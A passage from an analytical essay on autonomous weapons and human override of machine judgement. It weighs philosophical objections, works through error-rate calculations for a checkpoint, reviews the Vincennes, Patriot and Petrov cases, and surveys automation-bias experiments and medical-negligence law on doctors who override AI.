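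Respect for the people in the car gives a soldier a good reason to stop the machine from firing when he recognises the driver as the man who delivers the bread. It is much harder to justify firing against the machine's advice on the same grounds. Nagel's principle limits what we may do to people, and a soldier who shoots the driver against that advice owes him at least as good a reason as he would have without the machine.

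### Whether lawful killing requires human judgement

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a human has to decide on every killing, however good the machines become. His argument is roughly that applying the law of war requires interpretation, and that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake as well as to reach the right result. He holds that only a person can deliberate in this way, so an army that leaves the decision to a machine fails in its duty even if the machine distinguishes fighters from civilians more accurately than people do.

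Asaro compares this to a court. A defendant has a right to question the rules and how they apply to him. A program that convicted the right people more often than judges do would still deny him that right. The comparison is imperfect because the family in the car gets no hearing from the soldier either, since he has a few seconds to decide and they don't know that he is deciding.

Asaro thinks a person making a lethal decision needs time, training and information, and has to be accountable for it. A frightened guard at dusk may not meet that standard, so the argument could count against the guard as well as the machine. Asaro proposes using the better technology to advise people, and moving soldiers out of danger by letting them operate weapons remotely. That might provide many of the benefits Arkin hopes for without giving the decision to a machine.

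Anderson and Waxman find the objection hard to argue with because it rests on a moral principle that people either accept or do not. They also doubt that anyone could say how much autonomy is too much, since armies will automate weapons a little at a time. But laws often set limits on things that vary by degree, such as driving speed, and a rule that a person must approve each attack is clearer than most.

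The harm that rule does depends on what the person is allowed to do. If the soldier can only veto the machine's decision to fire, both must agree before a shot is fired, which can only reduce the number of families shot but lets more bombers through. Letting the soldier fire against the machine's decision can only increase the number of families shot. If either can fire alone and their mistakes are unrelated, they will fire on about 16 harmless cars in 1,000 and miss only 0.5% of bombers.

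Some designers would have the machine ask for help only when it is unsure. Sparrow objects that a machine that cannot be trusted to make ethical judgements cannot be trusted to notice when its judgements are doubtful. The objection goes too far, since a weather forecaster may often be wrong about rain and still judge well how confident to be. But it is a reason to let the soldier intervene without waiting for the machine to ask.

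Of these objections, Asaro's comes closest to supporting a soldier who overrides a machine's refusal to fire, because if the judgement belongs to a human, the machine's refusal cannot settle the matter. But the authority to decide does not make every decision to kill permissible. A judge has the authority to reach a verdict but may not ignore the evidence. Likewise, a soldier who fires at a car that the machine has classified as harmless must account for that classification as well as the evidence he would have had alone.

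### Easier wars

Leaders may hesitate to start a war because their own soldiers will die in it. If machines did the fighting, leaders might hesitate less. If that led to more wars, weapons that killed fewer civilians in each war could still kill more overall. If machines reduced civilian deaths by 40% in an average war, roughly the improvement at our checkpoint, five wars fought by machines would kill as many civilians as three fought by soldiers. The benefit would therefore disappear if the number of wars rose by two-thirds.

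Sparrow shares this worry and adds that states may use robots more aggressively in peacetime, since no pilot is at risk. He also mentions the legal scholar Paul Kahn's argument that a country's claim to be fighting to save foreigners' lives becomes harder to believe if its army protects its own soldiers by putting those foreigners in greater danger.

Anderson and Waxman reply that the objection amounts to "moral hostage-taking". Someone who withholds a more precise weapon to discourage leaders from going to war is leaving civilians and soldiers in danger to put pressure on those leaders. The driver at the checkpoint did not agree to a higher risk of being shot so that a future president would hesitate to go to war. They also note, and Sparrow agrees, that the worry is not specific to autonomous weapons, because remotely piloted drones and anything else that protects soldiers could make war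 easier too.

The charge is fair against anyone who accepts that the machine would save lives overall and still wants to withhold it, but less fair against someone who thinks the extra wars would kill more people than the machine saved. That person is also trying to protect civilians, including those in countries still at peace. Which of them is right depends on the number of extra wars, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

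This objection has little to do with how a soldier treats a car at a checkpoint. A veto might make leaders slightly more cautious if it required a guard to stand at the checkpoint, where a bomb could kill him, but not if he watched on a screen in another country. Letting soldiers fire when the machine refuses would not discourage a war.

### Killing on a larger scale

Machines might also let an army kill more people within a war. Sparrow explains that remotely piloted aircraft need a lot of satellite bandwidth, which limits how many can fly at once, and that autonomy would remove much of this limit. Autonomy could also let an army run more checkpoints. An army might have enough soldiers for 100 checkpoints but enough machines for 300. If 1,000 harmless cars reach each checkpoint, and soldiers fire on 10 of them while machines fire on 6, the soldiers will fire on 1,000 cars in total and the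 machines on 1,800. More families would die, even though each driver would be safer at any given checkpoint.

The worst possibility is a government that wants to kill civilians. A massacre usually needs many people, and some may refuse, warn the victims or testify later. If a commander orders 1,000 soldiers to attack a village and one in twenty refuses, he has 50 potential witnesses against him. With 1,000 machines, he needs only the few people who control their settings. A good record at checkpoints would not help the villagers, because the machines would be doing what the commander ordered.

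Arkin's ethical governor would do little to stop a government that planned a massacre, because the government could remove it or buy weapons without one. Anderson and Waxman expect that some country will eventually build and sell a weapon that attacks whoever is shooting at it and takes no account of nearby civilians. They use this to argue that the United States should develop standards for such weapons, and they doubt that a treaty would stop other countries from making them.

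Requiring human approval would slow the killing, because a person can properly consider only so many attacks in a day. It would also preserve the chance that somebody refuses, though an army would lose that chance if it treated every decision to hold fire as a crime. An unrestricted power to override the machine and fire, by contrast, would let a commander turn a machine programmed to follow the law on a village.

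## Overriding a machine: who is likely to be right when they disagree

Suppose a machine is wrong about one person in 50 and a soldier about one in 20. The machine will be right in most of their disagreements. But when the machine would fire and the soldier would hold, the soldier may usually be right, even though he makes more mistakes overall.

### A worked example

Suppose the machine and the soldier each judge whether the same people are civilians or fighters. The machine misjudges 2% of civilians and 2% of fighters, while the soldier misjudges 5% of each. Assume for now that their mistakes are unrelated, and let *c* be the share of civilians among the people they judge.

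If the machine would fire and the soldier would hold, either the person is a civilian whom the machine has misjudged, or a fighter whom the soldier has misjudged. The chance that the person is a civilian is therefore:

*c*(0.02)(0.95) / [*c*(0.02)(0.95) + (1 − *c*)(0.98)(0.05)]

If the machine would hold and the soldier would fire, it is:

*c*(0.98)(0.05) / [*c*(0.98)(0.05) + (1 − *c*)(0.02)(0.95)]

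| Chance that the person is a civilian | Half are civilians | 90% are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would fire, soldier would hold | 28% | 78% |
| Machine would hold, soldier would fire | 72% | 96% |

When half the people are civilians, the machine is right in 72% of disagreements, whether the soldier or the machine would fire. When 90% are civilians, a soldier who overrides the machine to hold fire is right 78% of the time, but one who overrides it to fire is right only 4% of the time.

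It may help to count cases. If the two assess 10,000 people, 9,000 of them civilians, the results on average are:

| | Civilians | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Both would fire | 9 | 931 |
| Only the machine would fire | 171 | 49 |
| Only the soldier would fire | 441 | 19 |
| Both would hold | 8,379 | 1 |

The machine and the soldier disagree about 680 people, and the machine is right about 490 of them, or 72%. But 441 of those 490 are civilians whom only the soldier would have shot, so in those cases the soldier has no machine fire to stop. Most soldiers who do stop the machine from firing are right, though a prosecutor who knew only the 72% figure might assume that such a soldier was probably wrong.

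### Why holding and firing differ

Before either judgement, the odds are 9 to 1 that the person is a civilian. The machine is 49 times as likely to choose to fire at a fighter as at a civilian (98% against 2%). The soldier is 19 times as likely to hold fire for a civilian as for a fighter (95% against 5%). If the machine would fire and the soldier would hold fire, the odds that the person is a civilian are 9 × 19 ÷ 49, or about 3.5 to 1. If the soldier would fire and the machine would hold fire, the odds are 9 × 49 ÷ 19, or about 23 to 1.

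The machine's judgement therefore counts for more than the soldier's, but the large number of civilians makes a decision to hold fire more likely to be right, whether it comes from the soldier or the machine. If more than 72% of the people are civilians, a soldier who wants to hold fire is more likely to be right than a machine that would fire.

At the checkpoint, where we supposed that only one car in 1,000 carries a bomb, the effect is much stronger. With the error rates we assumed there for the machine and the average soldier, the car is harmless about 98% of the time if only the machine would fire, and 99.5% if only the soldier would. Disagreement at a checkpoint like this is therefore a good reason not to shoot, whichever of them would fire. If both would fire, the car carries a bomb about 93% of the time.

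The result reverses where most people are fighters. If soldiers are attacking a trench where only 10% of the people are civilians, a soldier who disagrees with the machine and wants to fire is right 78% of the time, while one who disagrees and wants to hold fire is right only 4% of the time. An army therefore can't use the same rule everywhere for when soldiers should defer to the machine, even if the machine's error rates never change.

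### Shared mistakes, private knowledge and tricks

In practice, the soldier and the machine would make some of the same mistakes. Suppose again that 90% of the people are civilians, but that the soldier also makes half of the machine's mistakes. When he wants to stop the machine, he is right 69% of the time instead of 78%. If he makes nine in ten of the machine's mistakes, he is right only 36% of the time, because he catches few of its errors.

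Agreement between the soldier and the machine is also less reassuring when they share mistakes. About 1% of the people both would shoot are civilians if their mistakes are unrelated, compared with about 9% if the soldier shares half of the machine's mistakes.

Error rates are averages, and a soldier's reasons in a particular case may be much better or worse than usual. If he recognises the driver as the man who delivers bread, and such recognition is 200 times as likely with a harmless driver as with a bomber, he is probably right to stop the machine even if half of all drivers are bombers. But if he is so frightened or tired that he misjudges 20% of people, he is right only 42% of the times he stops the machine, even if 90% of the people are civilians. Someone reviewing his decision would need to know why he made it as well as how often soldiers make mistakes.

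The machine can also have information that the soldier lacks. If its thermal camera detects something hidden in the car door, the soldier's failure to see anything suspicious is weak evidence that the car is harmless. If the machine displayed what it had detected, the soldier could judge that evidence instead of guessing why the machine identified the car as a target.

The best argument for letting a soldier fire when the machine would not is that the enemy may be deceiving the machine. An enemy who understands the machine may find a disguise that fools it but not people, as the Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box. If the disguise makes the machine miss about half of all fighters, and 90% of the people are civilians, the chance that the soldier is about to shoot a civilian falls from 96% to 48%. That is still a terrible risk, so the soldier would need a better reason to fire than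 a general suspicion that the enemy uses disguises. An enemy could also try to make civilians look like fighters, perhaps to turn people against the army, and a soldier's ability to stop the machine would then be especially valuable.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Killing a civilian and sparing a fighter may do different amounts of harm, so it is not always best to follow whichever side is more likely to be right. Firing would do less harm on average only if a wrongful failure to fire were more than a certain number of times as harmful as a wrongful killing, and the table shows that number.

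| | Half are civilians | 90% are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Machine would fire, soldier would hold | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Machine would hold, soldier would fire | 2.6 | 23 |

If killing a civilian and sparing a fighter are equally bad mistakes, firing does less harm only in the top left case. If killing a civilian is three times as bad, the soldier should hold fire even in that case, although the machine is probably right that the person is a fighter.

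Sparing a fighter can also do more harm than a mistaken shot. In our earlier example, the bomber killed ten people and the mistaken shot killed four, so failing to fire was 2.5 times as harmful. Even at that ratio, firing does less harm only in the top left case, although the bottom left is very close. Where 90% of people are civilians, a soldier who wanted to fire against the machine's judgement would have to expect the fighter to do 23 times as much harm as a mistaken shot.

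This calculation leaves out the legal duty to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, and the option of waiting. A shot is irreversible, but a soldier who holds fire can often look again and change his mind two seconds later. Waiting adds little risk when the car is still 200 metres away, but at 20 metres he may not get another chance to decide.

### What the Vincennes recorded

People sometimes cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, as an example of a crew misled by its computer. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the ship's Aegis system was at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour.

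The official inquiry, US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. They differed on nearly everything that might have identified the plane:

| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
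| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code of the type that civilian aircraft use | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Path | Inside a civilian air corridor | Turning into an attack position |

The fighter identification probably began with a stray signal. A sailor used a separate console to query the plane's transponder, a device that answers with an identifying code. He aimed the console at the airport as the plane took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew away, and it probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the plane was an F-14, although Aegis never attached the military code to the plane it was tracking.

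The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Another sailor repeatedly called out, eventually yelling, that the plane was descending, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Three other crew members supported the claim, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently, so the captain may have heard one person's mistake several times. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit it.

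The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. The case therefore supports paying more attention to the machine, and it is closer to overriding the machine in order to fire than to obeying it. But the captain did not really override Aegis, because it could not identify types of aircraft and did not recommend holding fire.

The equipment also made the mistakes easier to make. The console did not automatically follow the plane as it moved, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The accurate record did little good because the people making the decision had to look for it on another display during a gunfight.

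The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified plane had left a partly military airfield, was heading towards the ship and had not answered its warnings. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the plane, and he had already let it pass the 20-mile point at which the ship had planned to shoot.

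The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same plane and judged it no threat. He had less to fear because the plane was not heading for his ship, but he also noticed that it was emitting no detectable radar signals. His judgement would have been useful on the Vincennes because he had reached it independently.

### Patriot crews in 2003

American Patriot batteries made nearly the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hawley (2007), in the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by these batteries, nine of them successful ones against ballistic missiles. In the other two, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The batteries shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

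The number of friendly aircraft over Iraq mattered in much the same way as the share of civilians in our example. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to only about 0.005% of those flights, but they made up 18% of all its engagements because real missiles were so rare. Not every flight came within range of a Patriot battery, so the true rate per encounter was different, but with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very reliable system could shoot some of them down.

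The crews were in a poor position to notice such mistakes. According to Hawley, tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training did not include this information. The culture around the system encouraged "trusting the system without question", and the training emphasised routine drills over judgement. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft. Their screens showed the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

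Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A crew that always accepts the machine's classification adds no evidence of its own, and neither does an officer who spends 20 seconds checking a name from Lavender. In both cases a human has formally approved the attack, but only the machine's judgement protects the target.

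More sceptical Patriot crews might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through. The system was largely automatic because its designers expected heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be deadly. None of the nine missiles that the batteries engaged caused coalition deaths or damage. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and fixing the system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed very badly.

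Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what their training and the culture around Patriot had taught them. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, notes that nobody was personally accountable for a Patriot shootdown of allied aircraft in 2003. An army can hardly expect soldiers to know when to override a machine after telling them to trust it and hiding its known faults.

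### Petrov and the missile warning

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, overrode a machine's warning on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at an early-warning centre when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

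Petrov knew things the satellites could not detect, so he did not need to be better than them at detecting missiles. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

The rarity of nuclear attacks also supported him. Suppose the chance of an American first strike on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but with any reasonable ones a false alarm would be much more likely than a real attack. Retaliating by mistake would also have been catastrophic, so this was close to an ideal case for overriding a machine to hold fire.

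Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have decided against retaliation even if he had reported an attack. He is also famous because he was right. By contrast, the crew of the USS Stark held fire while tracking an Iraqi jet in May 1987, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown a year later listed the Stark attack among the things that influenced the Vincennes captain. Famous cases like these show how overrides can go right or wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often each happens.

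### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

Experiments can give better estimates, although the volunteers are not making real decisions about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

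The robot's opinion was random and differed from the participant's half the time. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with a humanoid robot, either physically present or on a screen, and the second online with three virtual robots.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
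| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision about the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

There were only two possible answers, so when a participant and the robot disagreed, the robot was right only if the participant had been wrong. In the first experiment that happened about 28% of the time, but participants switched to the robot's answer in 58% of disagreements. They showed some judgement, because they switched less often when they had been right, and those who kept their answers had initially been more confident (66% on average, against 49%).

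Participants were also more cautious about changing an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The estimates of Holbrook and colleagues imply that the odds of reversing a decision about the missile were roughly twice as high when a participant had first identified an enemy. This is encouraging, because the robot's disagreement was more likely to talk people out of a strike than into one.

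It seems unfair to call all of these participants irrational. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but nobody told them its answers were random, and they never learned whether they had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, and its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, changing their answer would have been correct in about 78% of disagreements in the first experiment. The participants' main error was assuming that an unfamiliar machine was good at its job. Soldiers might assume the same about a machine their army issued, though they would have had training and might have seen it fail.

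People can trust machines too little as well as too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to a new machine might make them trust it more than they should, and an army would have to teach them about its weaknesses in some detail. However, the participants were members of the public, and knowing about AI in general is different from knowing how a particular weapon fails.

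In a more recent experiment, researchers showed participants real and computer-generated faces along with guidance from AI or from people. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that people with a positive view of AI may be at greater risk of being misled by it. An army that chose enthusiastic operators for its checkpoint machines might therefore be choosing the people least likely to catch the machines' mistakes.

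### Whether a team does better than its best member

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small but statistically significant, at about 0.23 standard deviations.

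Teams of people and AI tended to do better than people alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people. Teams also tended to lose performance on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. Whether to fire on a car is a decision, and we have supposed that the machine is better at it, so on this evidence a soldier assisted by the machine would probably make more mistakes than the machine alone.

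The experiments offer a serious argument for deferring to the machine, but they have limits. They were published between 2020 and 2023, so they used older AI systems, and few resembled combat. They mostly scored overall performance, which can hide the difference between shooting civilians and missing fighters. In most of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is only one way to combine two judgements.

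In our example of 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are civilians, a different arrangement does much better:

| Who decides | Civilians shot | Fighters missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Machine alone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Fire only if both would fire | 9 | 69 | 78 |
| Fire if either would fire | 621 | 1 | 622 |

Requiring the soldier and the machine to agree produces fewer mistakes than the machine makes alone, even though the soldier is the worse judge. But this works only if the soldier makes up his own mind. An army could ask him to commit to an answer before he sees the machine's, though at a checkpoint there may not be time. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first, but most of the harm came from letting them change those answers afterwards.

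Punishing soldiers for stopping the machine could have a similar effect. Suppose fear of prosecution makes a soldier go along with the machine in half the cases where it would fire and he would not. The number of civilians shot would rise from 9 to about 95, and the number of fighters stopped would rise by about 25. The soldier would still have a veto, but he would use it less often in the cases where, in this example, he is usually right.

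## Surgery and aviation: when overriding a machine counts as fault

A soldier who overrides a better machine and turns out to be wrong has made a mistake, but we don't blame people for every mistake. The comparison with surgery offers an account of when a mistake like this becomes a fault. It relies on the idea of a standard of care, which is the conduct that courts expect of a reasonably competent professional. Applied to doctors, the argument goes like this:

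1. A doctor is negligent if his treatment falls below the standard of care and harms the patient.
2. The standard of care follows what reliably works, so it rises when something better becomes available.
3. Some machine reliably makes a medical decision better than doctors do.
4. A doctor who overrides that machine without a good reason therefore falls below the standard of care.

To reach the soldier, someone has to add that soldiers resemble doctors in the ways that matter.

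### How a machine could become the standard of care

American courts accepted something like the second step long ago, outside medicine. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that it was negligent to sail the tugboat T.J. Hooper in the Atlantic without a working radio to receive storm warnings. Carrying a radio was not yet customary, but Hand thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

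In a later case he compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose having software check a scan costs $20, and one check in every 2,000 catches a cancer that would otherwise be missed. If a missed cancer does $500,000 worth of harm, each check prevents $250 of harm on average, so a clinic that skipped it to save $20 would be negligent.

Courts have traditionally been more lenient with doctors, judging them by what other doctors usually did. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted that this would not protect doctors for long. They argue that once software is demonstrably better at some kind of diagnosis, malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. They count software as better if it produces significantly fewer missed diseases or false alarms without producing more of the other. Our checkpoint machine would pass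 that test against the average soldier, because it fires on fewer harmless cars and misses fewer bombers.

Froomkin and colleagues also write that a doctor who overrides a machine that would do significantly better on its own takes "a terrible malpractice risk". This is almost exactly the claim on which the surgery comparison depends, but they present it as a danger. If doctors stop making their own diagnoses, they may lose the skill, and hospitals will have little but the machine's own decisions to train its successor on. A mistake the machine makes consistently could then go unnoticed. Froomkin and colleagues would change the law so that the standard of care requires a doctor to take a meaningful part in the diagnosis.

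The same danger exists at a checkpoint. Whenever a soldier rightly stops the machine from firing on a taxi with a gas tank in its boot, the army can learn about a fault in the software without anyone dying. If soldiers are afraid to stop the machine, taxi drivers will be killed before the army discovers the fault.

### Using a machine and obeying it

A duty to use a machine is different from a duty to do what it recommends. The Hooper needed a radio, but its captain did not have to turn back at every forecast of bad weather. A clinic might likewise have to run software on every scan while leaving its doctors free to reject the result.

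Froomkin and colleagues suggest that most doctors should arguably rely on a clearly better machine even when they prefer their own diagnosis. But they add in footnotes that a doctor who believes the machine's diagnosis is wrong has a duty to step in, and that following a ludicrous diagnosis could be negligent. These positions seem to conflict, since doctors who prefer their own diagnosis usually think the machine is wrong, and it is not obvious when they should defer to it.

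One way to reconcile these claims is to say that whether a doctor should defer depends on what she knows. Suppose the software marks a shadow on a scan as a tumour. A radiologist who is merely inclined to think the shadow is harmless should probably defer, because the software has analysed the same scan and is better at interpreting it. But she should not defer if she knows that a surgeon left a metal clip in that spot, because she then has information the software lacks, like the soldier who recognises the man who delivers the bread.

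Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under English law, a machine's better average performance is not enough to create a duty to defer to it. A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. It may also do better on average while making more mistakes about people with rare conditions or from groups that its training data barely covered. A patient who sued would therefore have to show that the machine's advantage was decisive in his own case, which Berz thinks patients could rarely do.

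In her view, a doctor could have a duty to follow a machine's advice only under these conditions:

- Regulators have approved the machine for this use.
- An institution such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in medical terms, why the machine made this recommendation.

Even then, the doctor may depart from the advice if she can explain why. She could point out, for example, that the patient is unlike those in the training data, but a vague unease about computers would not be enough.

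Under the 1957 English case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who overrides a machine is therefore fairly safe from a finding of negligence as long as a responsible body of doctors would do the same and can defend it. That protection would weaken as evidence for the machine accumulated, because ignoring the machine would become harder to justify logically.

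Berz does say that courts may treat a departure from official guidance as "presumptively negligent" unless the doctor can justify it. This is the closest medical counterpart to presuming that a soldier who overrides a machine is guilty. But the guidance would come from an institution that had weighed the evidence for and against the machine, whereas the soldier would be departing from a single output. The doctor also needs only good reasons to rebut the presumption, and if she fails, she loses a civil case, not a criminal one.

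Her discussion of missing evidence also applies to soldiers. An English court may interpret a missing record against whoever should have kept it. In one case, an employer had not carried out the noise assessments the law required, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. At the checkpoint, the army, not the soldier, controls the machine's logs. If the log that would explain his decision has disappeared, this principle counts against the army, whereas a presumption of guilt would make the soldier bear the consequences.

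### What courts and legislators have done

No court seems to have held a doctor negligent for overriding an AI system. Berz wrote in March 2026 that doctors had no general duty to follow AI recommendations. *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, says that no appellate court has yet ruled on who pays when a doctor follows bad advice from an AI. A blog post is weak evidence for a claim about every appellate court. Many malpractice cases also settle before judgement, so nobody can be sure how often the question has arisen.

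A doctor who overrides an AI may even be safer under existing law than one who obeys it. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) compared cases by whether the AI recommended the usual treatment, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Under American law as they described it, a doctor risks liability only if he departs from the usual treatment and the patient is harmed as a result. If the AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose, but the doctor gives the normal dose and the patient gets worse, the doctor would probably not be liable.

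AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that medical AI is safest when used as a "confirmatory tool". HealthExec quotes their prediction that, as this changed, doctors who gave unusual treatment would be able to cite the AI's advice in their defence well before courts blamed anyone for rejecting such advice. This is compatible with what Froomkin and colleagues say, because they describe the law after a machine's performance has been proven.

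Recent laws mostly try to keep people in charge. Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates since September 2025. Illinois barred AI systems from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy in August 2025. The European Union's AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, once that part of the Act applies. These laws protect the ability to override a machine, but a doctor can still be negligent in how she uses that ability.

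### What mock jurors think of doctors who override

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people would judge such cases. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which an AI recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every story. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

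In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, and a higher rating means the decision seemed more reasonable.

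| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Overrode it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, overriding the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by 0.68. Participants minded the override almost twice as much as the nonstandard dose. Price and colleagues would expect the opposite from a court applying the law of the time.

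The effect was much smaller in the repeat. American adults rated a doctor 0.42 points lower for overriding the AI. German doctors rated an override 0.76 points lower if it led to the nonstandard dose, but only 0.24 lower if it led to the standard one, and the second difference could easily be chance. They seem to have objected mainly to a colleague who ignored both the AI and normal practice. Even the lowest rating in the table, 3.87, is near the middle of the scale, so the average participant was closer to undecided than to condemning the doctor.

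A 2025 experiment in the journal NEJM AI looked at radiologists who had missed something on a scan. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 1,334 American adults took part and gives the share who would have held the radiologist liable:

| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

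Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's lead author, Michael Bernstein, who thinks a radiologist could be worse off missing something the AI found than missing it without AI.

But when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. At our checkpoint, about 86% of the machine's alarms would be false, because bombers are so rare. A tribunal that didn't hear that figure would probably judge a soldier much too harshly for ignoring an alarm.

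The way the radiologist worked also affected how people judged him. Penn State describes a follow-up experiment published in March 2026. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study, reports 282 participants. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if he had reviewed it twice, although he reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. A soldier with a few seconds to decide can't show diligence through a second review.

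In all of these experiments the patient comes to harm, which makes overriding look worse than it is. Real courts have the same problem, because patients who benefit from an override have no reason to sue. If doctors override a machine 100 times and are right 70 times, judges and juries see only the other 30 cases and may conclude that overriding is usually a mistake. Nobody investigates a soldier for stopping a machine from shooting a family, so a military prosecutor would see an equally skewed sample.

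### What surgical robots can do by themselves

The evidence so far concerns diagnosis and drug doses. The premise that a machine works better is much weaker for surgery itself. Surgeons already use many robots, but *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, classes most commercial ones as having no autonomy. The surgeon controls the instruments, so these robots make no independent decisions that the surgeon could override.

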